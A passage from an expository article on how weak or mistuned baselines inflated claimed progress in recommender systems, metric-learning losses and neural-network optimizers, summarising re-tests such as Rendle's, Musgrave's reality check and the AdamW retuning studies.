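| LLORMA, new in 2013 | 0.7815 | not rerun |
| MRMA, new in 2017 | 0.7634 | not rerun |

Bayesian matrix factorization and MRMA are tied for practical purposes. Adding information that Netflix competitors had used a decade earlier, such as the date of a rating and which films a user had rated, lowered the error to 0.7485. This is 0.0149 lower than MRMA's error, a gain nearly as large as the improvement from 2013 to 2017. Part of the gain came from giving the model data on which films each user had rated in the test set, though not the ratings themselves. The Netflix rules allowed this, and Rendle and colleagues report that scores were slightly worse without it. The tie between Bayesian matrix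 factorization and MRMA does not depend on this information.

The search that produced the 0.7720 covered only eight combinations of four regularization strengths and two learning rates, whereas the retrieval re-test had searched 27,500 settings of RM3. Judged only by the number of trials, this baseline would look barely tuned, but the eight combinations came from a range that had worked on the Netflix data. Vectors of length 64 already gave 0.7756, so longer vectors were not the main reason for the improvement.

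The papers with poor baselines had followed standard practice. Many reported standard deviations, and one gave 0.0004 for Bayesian matrix factorization. But that number only measures how much the score varies when the same set-up runs again, not the error from a poor set-up. A better set-up improved the score by 0.056. Sharing code doesn't solve the problem either, since anyone who runs the same poor settings gets the same poor score. Even a hyperparameter search can miss choices that an experienced user makes without thinking, such as shuffling the training data or subtracting the average rating first.

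Rendle and colleagues did not retune the newer methods, which they acknowledge might also improve. Their experiment shows that the published comparisons could not support the claimed ranking.

### The Netflix Prize as shared tuning

In the Netflix Prize, which ended in 2009, competitors tried to achieve an RMSE 10% lower than the 0.9514 of Netflix's own system. Netflix kept the test ratings secret and published the teams' scores on half of them. The winning entry, which combined many models from several teams, reached 0.8554.

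During the contest, many people tuned plain matrix factorization. An early version by Simon Funk scored 0.93 on the validation ratings, or roughly 0.923 on the public leaderboard. Later teams reported 0.9094, 0.9028, 0.8998 and finally 0.8985, still with basic matrix factorization. The total improvement of about 0.025 was large for the contest, in which the leading score improved by less than 0.01 between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes. Judging the method by Funk's version would have greatly underestimated it.

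MovieLens 10M also had public data and a common split, so standardization alone doesn't explain why its baselines stayed poor. Rendle and colleagues point to incentives. Netflix Prize competitors gained from any reduction in error, even one from an old method, whereas a researcher who improves an old method on MovieLens 10M has little that a conference will publish. The Netflix results also held up better, since the methods that did best in that contest were also the best on MovieLens 10M once someone set them up properly.

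### The dot product against a neural network

*Neural Collaborative Filtering* (2017) proposed replacing the dot product with a multilayer perceptron, a neural network that takes the user's and the item's vectors and learns how to combine them into a score. The paper's NeuMF model adds a weighted dot product to this network. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function, including the dot product, so it seemed that the network should do at least as well.

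In *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*, Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020) tuned plain matrix factorization while keeping the original data splits, evaluation code and training objective. They used validation data to choose the learning rate, the regularization and the number of unchosen items to use as negative examples. For each user, every method ranked one hidden item among 100 random ones.

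| | MovieLens 1M: hit rate at 10 | NDCG at 10 | Pinterest: hit rate at 10 | NDCG at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuMF | 0.7093 | 0.4349 | 0.8777 | 0.5576 |
| SLIM | 0.7162 | 0.4468 | 0.8679 | 0.5601 |
| Matrix factorization (iALS) | 0.7111 | 0.4383 | 0.8762 | 0.5590 |
| Matrix factorization, tuned in 2020 | 0.7294 | 0.4523 | 0.8895 | 0.5794 |

The first three rows come from the longer study by Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues. The tuned dot product also beat the original 2017 paper's scores on every measure and at every vector length but one, even though the 2017 researchers had picked their best training pass by its test score.

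The original paper included a form of matrix factorization with an extra weight w for each position in the vectors, which can make regularization useless unless the penalty also covers the weights. If training divides every user and item vector by 10 and multiplies the weights by 100, all the scores stay the same, because each term is w · p · q, but the penalty on the vectors falls to a hundredth. Rendle and colleagues suspect that this happened, because the original results did not improve with longer vectors, whereas theirs did.

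They also tested the argument that a network can approximate anything. They generated artificial data in which the right answer was a dot product plus noise, then trained networks on it. With vectors of length 128 and 128,000 users, the network's RMSE was more than 0.02 above that of a plain dot product. On real rating data, a difference of 0.01 is very large. More data and wider networks reduced the gap. So the network can learn a dot product, but it needs a lot of data to learn what matrix factorization has built in.

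This re-test did not retune the neural methods either, so a better network might still win. *Rethinking Neural vs. Matrix-Factorization Collaborative Filtering* (Xu, Ruan and colleagues, 2021) replied with a theoretical analysis showing that the two approaches have similar expressive power when the models are large and that their relative advantages depend on the setting, so the theory doesn't favor the dot product in general. *Reenvisioning the comparison between Neural Collaborative Filtering and Matrix Factorization* (Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues, 2021), an independent replication, retrained both and again found a higher hit rate for matrix factorization, by 0.731 to 0.695 on MovieLens 1M and 0.890 to 0.870 on Pinterest. NeuMF did recommend a wider range of items and give more varied lists, which some services may value more than a small gain in accuracy.

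### Whether authors should run their rivals' methods

Rendle and his co-authors conclude from the MovieLens results that researchers who run someone else's method rarely know how well it could do. They would discourage researchers from running many baselines from scratch and have them compare instead with scores that a whole community has worked to improve on standard benchmarks. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues recommend almost the opposite. They want researchers to include baselines from several families of methods in each paper and tune all of them for every dataset.

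The table above gives some support to Rendle's view. The iALS score comes from researchers who wanted to find out how good older methods were and gave each one 50 trials. A year later, specialists in matrix factorization still got clearly higher scores from a closely related version with a different training objective. A researcher with a competing method to promote will probably miss even more of what an older method can do.

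But community tuning takes years and needs a benchmark that many people care about. A researcher with a new task or dataset has no community-tuned score to cite, so she has to run the baselines herself, and the best advice available is to tune several families of them. Competitions also have drawbacks. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues mention the common criticism that they reward small leaderboard gains over new ideas, and add that no recommender is best on every dataset. Overfitting to one test set seems a smaller worry for the Netflix competition, because the public and hidden leaderboards differed only slightly in their order.

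### Re-tests of 2025 and 2026

The problem has persisted even though researchers know about it. In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) examined recommenders that try to infer why a user is browsing. They selected 13 recent papers from leading venues and could run the code of five (38%), almost the same share as in the 2019 study. For each of the five, at least one tuned traditional method consistently performed better.

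Their test of DGCF, one of these models, also shows how easily a re-test can mistune the new method. On the Gowalla dataset, the inventors' code and settings gave a recall at 20 of 0.133, although their paper reported 0.179. With settings that other researchers had found, including a larger batch size, DGCF reached 0.173. The random-walk method RP³β scored 0.183. If Shehzad and colleagues had stopped at 0.133, they would have greatly exaggerated the gap between DGCF and RP³β. For another model, KGIN, they found that overlap between the training and test data affected 17,290 of 23,566 users on one dataset. After they removed the duplicates and made a new split, simple methods beat KGIN on that dataset too.

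The evidence on recommenders built from language models is more mixed. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs in Recommendation Tasks*, tested up to 17 large models on five datasets and found that they outperformed conventional recommenders. The largest gain among many comparisons was 170% in NDCG, for predicting the next item in a sequence, but the models were too slow for real-time use. Language models may also have seen the test users' choices during their original training, and tuning a baseline trained only on the official training set wouldn't remove that advantage. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, exposed models to benchmark data and found that relevant leaked data produced large but spurious gains.

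Newer designs are also hard to compare because researchers have tested them under different conditions. Some language-model recommenders represent each item by a short code, called a semantic ID, and generate the code of the next item. *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?* (2026) notes that no one had systematically compared these codes within one experimental framework, even though they had become a mainstream choice. *Eval4DiRec* (2026) provides a common framework for recommenders based on diffusion models, which learn to recover data from noise. It reports that practical details substantially affect how well these recommenders perform.

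Language models can also reorder another recommender's list, and the measured gain depends on how strong that recommender is. *LLM as Explainable Re-Ranker for Recommendation System* (2025) reports significant gains when the original list was random or came from a weak method such as item-based collaborative filtering. With stronger recommenders, the gains were small and not statistically significant (p-values of about 0.1 to 0.2). Reordering made the list worse when it came from an exceptionally strong system that used a graph of facts about users and items.

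## Metric learning: a decade of losses under equal conditions

Rendle and colleagues retuned only the older recommenders. In metric learning, researchers retuned old and new methods alike under the same conditions.

Metric learning trains a network to turn each image into a vector, called an embedding, so that images of the same class get nearby vectors. An image search engine can answer a query by returning the images with the nearest vectors. Because the network must also work on classes that weren't in its training data, such as a new person's face, researchers train it on half of a dataset's classes and test it on the other half. Three datasets are standard: CUB200 (11,788 photos of 200 kinds of birds), Cars196 (16,185 photos of 196 kinds of cars) and Stanford Online Products, or SOP (120,053 photos of 22,634 products). The usual score is recall at 1, also called precision at 1, the share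 of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class.

### Two old losses and their successors

Much of the research concerned the loss, the function that training tries to make as small as possible. The contrastive loss, from 2006, takes a pair of images from the same class, at distance d_p, and a pair from different classes, at distance d_n:

L = [d_p − m_pos]₊ + [m_neg − d_n]₊, where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise.

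Training pulls the matching pair together until its distance falls below m_pos, and pushes the other pair apart until its distance exceeds m_neg. The same two thresholds apply to every pair, even though some classes look more alike than others. The triplet loss avoids this by comparing distances with each other. It takes an anchor image, a positive image from the same class and a negative image from another class:

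L = [d_ap − d_an + m]₊

The triplet loss only requires the negative to be farther from the anchor than the positive by a margin m. If the positive is at distance 0.4 and the negative at 1.2, the loss is zero when m is 0.1 but 0.2 when m is 1, so training with the larger margin keeps adjusting a triplet that is already in the right order.

Later losses changed which images are compared and how much each one counts. N-pairs (2016), also known as InfoNCE, compares each matching pair with all the other pairs in the batch, the group of images the network processes in one training step. The margin loss (2017) learns its threshold during training. The multi-similarity loss (2019) weights pairs by their relative similarity, and FastAP (2019) is designed to maximize average precision within the batch. Classification losses instead learn a vector for each class and compare images with these vectors.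 Two of them, CosFace (2018) and ArcFace (2019), come from face verification and add a margin between classes.

### What changed along with the loss

In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found that papers proposing a new method had often changed other things too. They name many of these papers on an accompanying web page.

- Newer papers often used better networks than their competitors had. With no metric learning at all, GoogleNet has a recall at 1 of 41.1 on CUB200, ResNet50 48.7 and BN-Inception 51.1. The 2017 paper that introduced the margin loss used ResNet50, while all its competitors used GoogleNet.
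- Longer embeddings score higher. One 2019 paper used 512 or 1,536 numbers per image, but five of the six results it compared itself with used 64.
- Four papers described a simple way of cropping the training images, but their code used a more varied one that reduces overfitting.
- Another 2019 paper did not mention that its code froze some of the network's normalization settings. A note in the code puts the benefit at 2 points on CUB200.
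- Most papers had no validation set. Researchers checked the test score at intervals during training and reported the highest, which adds best-of-N inflation.
- Some accuracy measures were uninformative. Normalized mutual information, which compares clusters of embeddings with the true classes, favors datasets with many classes. A GoogleNet with random weights scores 81.2 out of 100 on SOP.

### Fifty trials for every loss

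Musgrave and colleagues mainly used a stricter measure, MAP@R. This is the mean average precision used in document retrieval, but computed over only the R nearest images, where R is the number of other images in the query's class. If R is 10 and only the first and tenth images are correct, the score is (1 + 0.2)/10 = 0.12. If only the first two are correct, it is 0.20. Recall at 1 would be perfect in both cases.

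In "A Metric Learning Reality Check" (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim tested 13 losses, plus one combination of a loss with mining, which selects the most informative pairs. All 14 methods used a BN-Inception network pretrained on the ImageNet image collection, with 128-dimensional embeddings, batches of 32 images, and the same cropping, optimizer and network learning rate. For each method on each of three datasets, an automated search tried 50 settings of the loss's own hyperparameters, using earlier results to choose the next setting. To score a setting, they split the training classes into four parts and trained four models, each validated on a different part. They then trained with the best setting ten times and averaged the test scores. The search alone required training 8,400 models.

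The table gives MAP@R in percent for the two oldest losses and all those from 2018 and 2019. Each score uses the joined embeddings of the four models.

| Method | Year | CUB200 | Cars196 | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric learning | | 14.2 | 5.9 | 23.4 |
| Contrastive | 2006 | 26.5 | 24.9 | 44.4 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 23.7 | 23.0 | 43.4 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 26.7 | 27.6 | 46.9 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 26.5 | 27.2 | 47.4 |
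| FastAP | 2019 | 23.5 | 23.1 | 43.6 |
| SNR | 2019 | 25.8 | 25.0 | 44.5 |
| Multi-similarity | 2019 | 24.7 | 28.1 | 45.8 |
| Multi-similarity with mining | 2019 | 26.5 | 27.0 | 46.6 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 26.5 | 27.1 | 47.4 |

On CUB200, the contrastive loss practically ties with the best method and has the highest precision at 1 (68.1) of all 14. On Cars196 and SOP, the best newer loss leads by about 3 points, well beyond the confidence intervals of half a point or less. So there was some progress, though far less than the papers had claimed. CosFace and ArcFace, which do well on all three datasets, had been available for a year or two, but metric learning papers had consistently left out losses from face verification.

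### Papers against reality

The paper's best-known figure plots precision at 1 by the year of each method, in two panels. In the first, which uses the scores reported in the original papers, the scores climb steeply from the two old losses to the losses of 2019. In the second, which uses the scores from the re-test, the line is nearly flat. Many papers had reported scores more than twice as high as the contrastive loss's, but in the re-test the largest relative gain in precision at 1 was under 5% on Cars196 and SOP, and there was no gain on CUB200.

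The published gains start from very poor baseline scores. The 2016 paper on the lifted structure loss reported scores of 26.4 on CUB200 and 21.7 on Cars196 for the contrastive loss. This baseline was mistuned, but four later papers, the last from 2019, repeated the 26.4. The 2016 implementation used only N/2 pairs from a batch of N images, so a batch of 32 would supply 16 of the 496 possible pairs. It also set the triplet margin to 1, whereas the search by Musgrave and colleagues found best values between about 0.05 and 0.12.

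The copied score is lower than the 41.1 that GoogleNet gets on CUB200 without any metric learning, although that score has the advantage of 512-dimensional embeddings. Only one of the papers that Musgrave and colleagues list reported a much higher CUB200 score for the contrastive loss, 55.0, and its authors had reimplemented some of the older methods themselves.

When papers copy their baselines from earlier work, reported scores can rise over the years even if no loss is better than another. Suppose every new loss were exactly as good as the contrastive loss. A team that switched to a better network in 2017 would beat the copied baseline of 26.4 by a wide margin, and a team that also lengthened the embeddings in 2018 would beat the first team. Each team would credit its loss for a real improvement that came from other parts of the system.

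In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) use the figure to illustrate how poor evaluation wastes time. They count more than four years of research effort, plus the time practitioners spent studying complicated losses when the contrastive loss would probably have served them well. They also say that no real progress is visible, which goes too far given the 3-point gains on two of the three datasets.

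### Whether equal conditions are fair

A loss designed for one network may do poorly on another, so testing every loss on the same network could put some at a disadvantage. Musgrave and colleagues reply that no theory predicts which loss would benefit from a different network, optimizer or embedding size, and that varying all of these would make the search too large. But two other re-tests suggest that the effect can be large, even if no theory predicts it.

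Fehérvári, Ravichandran and Appalaraju (2019), in *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms*, compared 12 methods on CUB200 with two networks. The margin loss beat the triplet loss by 51.3 to 50.9 with BN-Inception and by 59.6 to 48.2 with ResNet50. They kept the other settings the same when they switched to ResNet50, so part of the larger gap may come from settings that didn't suit that network.

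The comparison also needed a rule for what counts as equal embedding size. Most methods got 64 numbers of 32 bits each per image, but one classification loss got 2,048 one-bit values, which take the same storage. That loss had the highest recall at 1 on all three datasets. Giving every method the same number of values would have been just as defensible and might have changed the result.

Roth, Milbich and colleagues (2020) compared 14 losses in *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning*, using ResNet50 with 128-dimensional embeddings. They tuned each loss with a small search around its inventors' settings and averaged the results over five runs. They too found the losses much closer in performance than the literature suggested. The contrastive loss had a recall at 1 of 61.5 on CUB200 and 73.2 on SOP, compared with 63.1 and 78.4 for the margin loss,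 one of the two best overall.

With BN-Inception, Musgrave and colleagues had found the margin loss to be the worst of their 14 methods on CUB200 and SOP. The network may be one reason, since the margin loss's inventors had used ResNet50. Sampling, the rule for choosing training examples, may be another. Roth and colleagues ran the margin loss with the distance-weighted sampling its inventors had proposed with it, whereas Musgrave and colleagues tested the loss alone. In the experiments by Roth and colleagues, the triplet loss scored 67.9 on SOP with random triplets and 77.4 with distance-weighted ones. A baseline reported only as "the triplet loss" could therefore be very weak or close to the best.

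Batch size is the only condition for which Musgrave and colleagues accept that theory predicts an advantage. Losses that compare images with each other have more pairs to learn from in a large batch, while classification losses depend less on batch size. Musgrave and colleagues used a batch size of 32 to save computing time, then repeated the CUB200 experiment with 256. FastAP rose from 23.5 to 26.2 in MAP@R, and multi-similarity from 24.7 to 26.9. The contrastive loss fell from second place to fifth but stayed within a point of the best. *Recall@k Surrogate Loss with Large Batches and Similarity Mixup* (2021) later proposed a loss trained with batches of up to about 4,000 images, which a fixed batch of 32 would handicap badly. But large batches need more memory, which someone working with large images may not have.

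Giving every loss 50 trials favors the losses with fewer hyperparameters. The triplet loss has only one, so 50 trials cover its range thoroughly, but they cover the space of SoftTriple's five less thoroughly. SoftTriple still beat the triplet loss on every dataset.

The ranking of the losses therefore depends on conditions that the researchers chose, but the main conclusion does not. In both 2020 re-tests, the contrastive loss came within a few points of the best methods, and neither re-test found anything like the published doubling. Which conditions to hold equal depends on the question. Someone choosing a loss for a particular network and a fixed amount of memory needs a comparison with both held constant. Someone looking for the best complete system should give each method the network, batch size and sampling that suit it, within the same total resources. A general answer requires tests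 under several sets of conditions, as in the second experiment on CUB200.

### Metric learning since 2020

A new idea can still show a gain under equal conditions. Roth and colleagues also tested a simple change to training, which occasionally swaps the positive and negative images so that the embeddings keep more varied information. With the same network and batch size, this raised the contrastive loss's score on Cars196 from 75.8 to 81.1, but it barely changed the margin loss's score on SOP. The modified versions had an extra hyperparameter, though, and Roth and colleagues were testing their own method.

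Some later papers added a stricter test but kept the old one. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Relational Metric Learning*, concede that readers could question their standard results for lack of a validation set, and add experiments under the protocol of Musgrave and colleagues. Yang, Bastan and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Proxy-based Loss for Deep Metric Learning*, also use two protocols, and under one of them they still report the best result on the test set. *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning* (2024) runs several leading losses again, including a recent one, ten times each, but leaves a full comparison of recent losses to future work.

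Meanwhile, researchers have moved to larger networks with broader prior training. *Efficient and Discriminative Image Feature Extraction for Universal Image Retrieval* (2024) combines a general-purpose image model with margin-based losses such as those from face recognition. *Variance & Greediness* (2026) compares losses on a frozen network, training only a small add-on in batches of 512. InfoNCE has a temperature that controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the hardest comparisons, and the paper sets it to 0.07. Musgrave and colleagues found best values between 0.0002 and 0.04, but their best value on CUB200 rose with batch size, so 0.07 may be reasonable for a batch of 512.

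The choice of network can still matter more than the choice of loss. *Three Things to Know about Deep Metric Learning* (2024) uses vision transformers to compare SAP, which targets average precision, with RS@k, the large-batch loss from 2021. On Cars196, both have a recall at 1 of 78.1 with ViT-B/32. RS@k leads 89.5 to 86.2 with ViT-B/16, which divides the image into smaller patches, but trails 90.4 to 91.3 with the larger ViT-L/16.

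## Training algorithms: when the search space decides the winner

Musgrave and colleagues trained every loss with the same optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training. Many other papers propose new optimizers and compare them with old ones. Researchers must choose a learning rate and other hyperparameters for each optimizer, so the result of such a comparison depends on how they choose them.

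At each training step, the computer calculates a gradient g for every weight w, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts g times the learning rate η from the weight. Momentum, from 1964, adds up past gradients, so that steps in a consistent direction grow longer:

v ← γ · v + g, then w ← w − η · v

Here γ, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly old gradients fade. Adam, from 2015, keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides one by the root of the other:

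m ← β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g
s ← β₂ · s + (1 − β₂) · g²
w ← w − α · m / (√s + ε)

This leaves out a correction that matters mostly in the first steps of training. The division evens out how far each weight moves. If one weight's gradient is always 0.001 and another's is always 10, momentum moves the second weight 10,000 times as far as the first, whereas Adam moves both about equally far. Adam's inventors added ε only to prevent division by zero, and most researchers leave it at 10⁻⁸.

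### How Adam contains momentum

Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* that Adam can imitate momentum. When ε is much larger than √s, Adam's step is close to (α/ε) · m. If β₁ equals γ, m is always (1 − γ) times momentum's v. Setting α to ε · η / (1 − γ) therefore makes Adam's step close to η · v, which is momentum's step. In the example above, raising ε to 1,000 is enough to make Adam move the second weight about 9,900 times as far as the first.

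One optimizer includes another if, for any settings of the other, it has settings that reproduce the other's steps as closely as desired for any sequence of gradients. Momentum includes SGD because setting the momentum coefficient γ to 0 gives SGD. Adam includes momentum, so with unlimited tuning it cannot do worse than momentum on the measure the researcher tunes for.

But nobody can tune without limit, and earlier experiments suggested that the argument had no practical importance. In an influential 2017 study, Wilson and colleagues found that Adam had worse validation accuracy than SGD on every task they tried. They had tuned only the learning rate and its decay schedule. Schneider and colleagues tuned only the learning rate in their 2019 optimizer benchmark. Choi and colleagues repeated part of both studies, then widened the search.

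| Task | Tuning only the learning rate | Tuning more hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 network, small photos (CIFAR-10) | Adam worse than SGD and momentum | All nearly equal |
| Convolutional network, small photos (CIFAR-100) | Adam worse than momentum | Adam best, then momentum, then SGD |
| LSTM, text of *War and Peace* | SGD slightly ahead of Adam and momentum | Adam best, then momentum, then SGD |

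On the first task, Adam seems to have caught up by using an ε so large that it behaved like momentum. The final search range for ε was 10⁶ to 10¹⁰, at least 14 orders of magnitude above the default. On a larger language-modelling task, where the range was 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³, Adam had a real advantage, needing only 60% as many steps as momentum to reach the target error. Fixing ε at 10⁻⁸ might therefore do little harm on one task but determine the ranking on another.

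Choi and colleagues conclude that the search space may be the most important factor behind published rankings of optimizers. They treat Adam with a fixed ε and Adam with a tuned ε as different optimizers, which removes the contradiction with the earlier studies. They chose their final search ranges after one or more rounds of exploratory runs, which they did not include in their trial counts.

### When a wider search gives a weaker baseline

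When trials are limited, a wider search space can give worse results than a narrower one inside it, despite what the inclusion argument might suggest. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) show this in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*. They tuned AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay), in a narrow search space and in a broad one that contained it. They ran 100 random settings from each space, then repeatedly drew 20 of the results and kept the best. The table gives the median of these best scores for five of their eight tasks.

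| Task and measure | Narrow search | Broad search |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photos, ResNet-50: error | 23.3% | 24.3% |
| ImageNet photos, vision transformer: error | 22.0% | 23.6% |
| Speech recognition, Conformer: word error | 7.6% | 8.1% |
| Speech recognition, DeepSpeech: word error | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| Translation: BLEU (higher is better) | 31.35 | 31.00 |

The narrow search did better on all eight tasks, though on two the gap was tiny. About a tenth of the broad space lies within the narrow ranges for learning rate and weight decay, so on average only two of the 20 trials land there. Both columns are AdamW, but someone could label the narrow search a new optimizer and the broad search a baseline, and the new optimizer would appear to win on every task.

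The goal of the tuning matters too. Dahl and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with AdamW for 186,666 steps and for 233,333 steps, lowering the learning rate gradually until the end of each run. The median errors were 22.7% and 22.6%, a difference too small to distinguish from the variation between random seeds. A researcher who wants to publish the lowest error will choose the longer run. If a later paper reports the same error in 186,666 steps and claims a 1.25× speed-up, the entire gain may come from setting a shorter schedule.

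### A demon with a computing budget

If two reasonable search spaces give opposite results, a researcher can unknowingly decide the winner by choosing one of them. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, call this hyperparameter deception. They too reran the VGG-16 experiment. SGD clearly won when Adam's other settings were left at their defaults, but the optimizers were essentially equal when ε was also tuned. Statistical significance did not protect against this problem, just as small standard deviations had not on MovieLens 10M.

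"Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It" analyzes the whole procedure that leads from tuning to a conclusion, including the search ranges, the random seeds, the results, and the rule the researcher uses to draw a conclusion from them. It imagines a demon, adapted from Descartes, that can run any permitted search with any seed and delete results before the researcher sees them, but has limited computing time. In a comparison of SGD and Adam, the procedure is open to deception if the demon could lead the researcher to conclude that SGD outperforms Adam and could also have led her to conclude the opposite. The demon represents the worst that accident, habit and selective reporting could do, so the researcher can be deceived even if no one is dishonest.

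To defend against the demon, the researcher accepts p only if no search it could run within time t would have led her to the opposite conclusion. Under this rule, she would not have accepted that SGD beats Adam on VGG-16, provided t was long enough for the second search. Cooper and colleagues use modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, to prove that such defences work, and they build and test a defended version of random search.

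The guarantee covers only the consistency of conclusions, so the optimizer that wins may not be the better one. It also depends on which searches are permitted. If a demon can give Adam only absurdly high learning rates, it can make Adam lose to any other optimizer, and the researcher would never conclude that Adam wins. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), Cooper's later thesis, acknowledges that what counts as a reasonable choice depends on what the research community accepts. According to the thesis, a defended procedure always exists, but finding an efficient one depends on the task.

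### Retuning AdamW for language models

Pretraining, in which a language model first learns to predict ordinary text, accounts for most of training costs, so a faster optimizer would save a lot of money. Many papers have claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW, yet most developers still used AdamW in 2025. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten newer optimizers with a carefully tuned AdamW.

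*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* found that a widely used AdamW baseline was mistuned. Several papers proposing new optimizers had copied AdamW's settings, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006, from GPT-3, a 2020 language model. For a model with 100 million weights, changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as those claimed for most of the new optimizers.

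Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately, starting from settings like those its inventors had recommended. They tried a range of values for one hyperparameter while holding the rest fixed, and kept a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this for each hyperparameter in turn until no further change helped. For AdamW, they searched over the learning rate, weight decay, β₁, β₂, ε, batch size, the length of the warmup period during which the learning rate rises, and the limit on gradient size. In one example, a longer warmup and a smaller batch lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263.

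They repeated the full search for six combinations of model size and amount of training text. For six more, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had changed with scale. Even this took too much compute for their largest models, with 1.2 billion weights, so they fitted a formula to the best settings at smaller sizes and used it to predict settings for the largest. They checked one prediction for AdamW against a full search at that size, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best the search found.

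Speed-ups were measured against a fitted curve that predicts AdamW's final loss for any amount of training text. If another optimizer reaches a certain loss with 10 billion tokens (word fragments) and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speed-up is 1.3.

| Optimizer | Claimed speed-up | Speed-up over tuned AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | Not significant below 0.5 billion weights |
| MARS, Cautious AdamW | 2 | Below 1.2 on average for optimizers of this type |
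| Muon | 2 | About 1.3 up to 0.5 billion weights, 1.1 at 1.2 billion |
| SOAP | 1.4 | About 1.3 up to 0.5 billion weights, 1.1 at 1.2 billion |

No optimizer exceeded 1.4 in any setting. SOAP's claim was the closest to the measured value, and its paper was one of the few with an independently tuned AdamW. Muon and SOAP belong to a group of optimizers that treat a layer's weights as a matrix and multiply the gradient by other matrices, whereas Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately. The matrix-based group was consistently the fastest on small models.

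The advantage shrank as the models grew. At 1.2 billion weights, Muon and SOAP were no longer clearly better than NAdamW, a small modification of AdamW based on an idea from 2016. On ten standard tests of language ability, the model trained with AdamW averaged 67.15 and the model trained with Muon averaged 66.98. Wen and colleagues also fitted curves that predict a slightly higher loss for Muon than for AdamW at 7 billion weights, but this is a long extrapolation from 16 runs. They measured speed-ups by the amount of training text used, not by running time. Matrix methods can take up to 10% longer per step even in a good implementation, which would cancel most of a 1.1-fold speed-up.

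Sophia's inventors tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would have been with full shuffling. The baseline was therefore well tuned, but for a data pipeline that few others would want to use.

Wen and colleagues changed one hyperparameter at a time, so their search could itself have missed good settings that work only in combination. For example, it was unlikely to find settings that make Adam imitate momentum, because raising ε without also raising the learning rate makes the steps too small. This probably did little harm to AdamW's results here, because Adam's evened-out steps help substantially on language models.

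### A second benchmark with a different winner

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) ran a similar comparison at about the same time in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, training 2,900 models using roughly 30,000 GPU hours. For models with 720 million weights, the best optimizers were AdEMAMix, which adds a second, much slower average of past gradients to AdamW, and MARS, which is meant to reduce gradient noise. Both beat Muon, whereas Wen and colleagues had found Muon faster than MARS.

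Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to batch size. In the experiments that Semenov and colleagues tuned most thoroughly, each batch held about 20,000 or 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Gradients from small batches are noisier, which favors methods that average the noise away. Semenov and colleagues did use large batches for their 720-million-weight models, but with learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, partly carried over from smaller models. Wen and colleagues found that rates of 0.004 to 0.008 worked best at a similar size. This explanation comes from one of the two competing teams, and it doesn't resolve the disagreement over AdEMAMix, which Wen and colleagues did not test.

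Semenov and colleagues found that AdamW's rank depends heavily on batch size and training length. On their smallest models, with large batches and short training, nearly every newer method beat AdamW. With small batches and long training, AdamW ranked second, behind AdEMAMix. They also found that the common β₂ value of 0.95 did worse in long runs than 0.999, so a researcher who copies the common value for a long run would weaken the baseline without noticing.

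SOAP, MARS and Muon with weight decay beat a tuned AdamW in both studies when batches were fairly large, so their advantage is real, at least on models of up to about half a billion weights. AdEMAMix had strong results in one study. Neither study supports a general twofold speed-up, and neither tested models close in size to the leading commercial ones.

### AlgoPerf: competitors choose the search space, organizers run the test

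Dahl and colleagues introduced the AlgoPerf competition so that the inventors of a new optimizer would not also control its baselines. A working group of MLCommons, an association that maintains machine learning benchmarks, organizes the competition. Competitors submit a complete training algorithm, and the organizers run it on a fixed set of tasks on identical machines. The score depends on how quickly the algorithm reaches a target error on each task.

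In the main division, each submission must include one search space to be used for all tasks. The organizers draw five settings from it, train with each, and keep the fastest run that reaches the target. They repeat this five times with new random seeds and take the median. An algorithm that needs 50 trials to find a good setting therefore scores worse. A second division allows no outside tuning, so any tuning the algorithm does during training counts towards its time. The organizers also test slightly altered versions of the tasks, which nobody has seen in advance, to discourage competitors from fitting their methods to the known ones.

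This arrangement deals with two sources of weak baselines. People who know each method and want it to win choose its search space, and every entry serves as a baseline for the others. The organizers also ran tens of thousands of trials on their own baselines before the competition.

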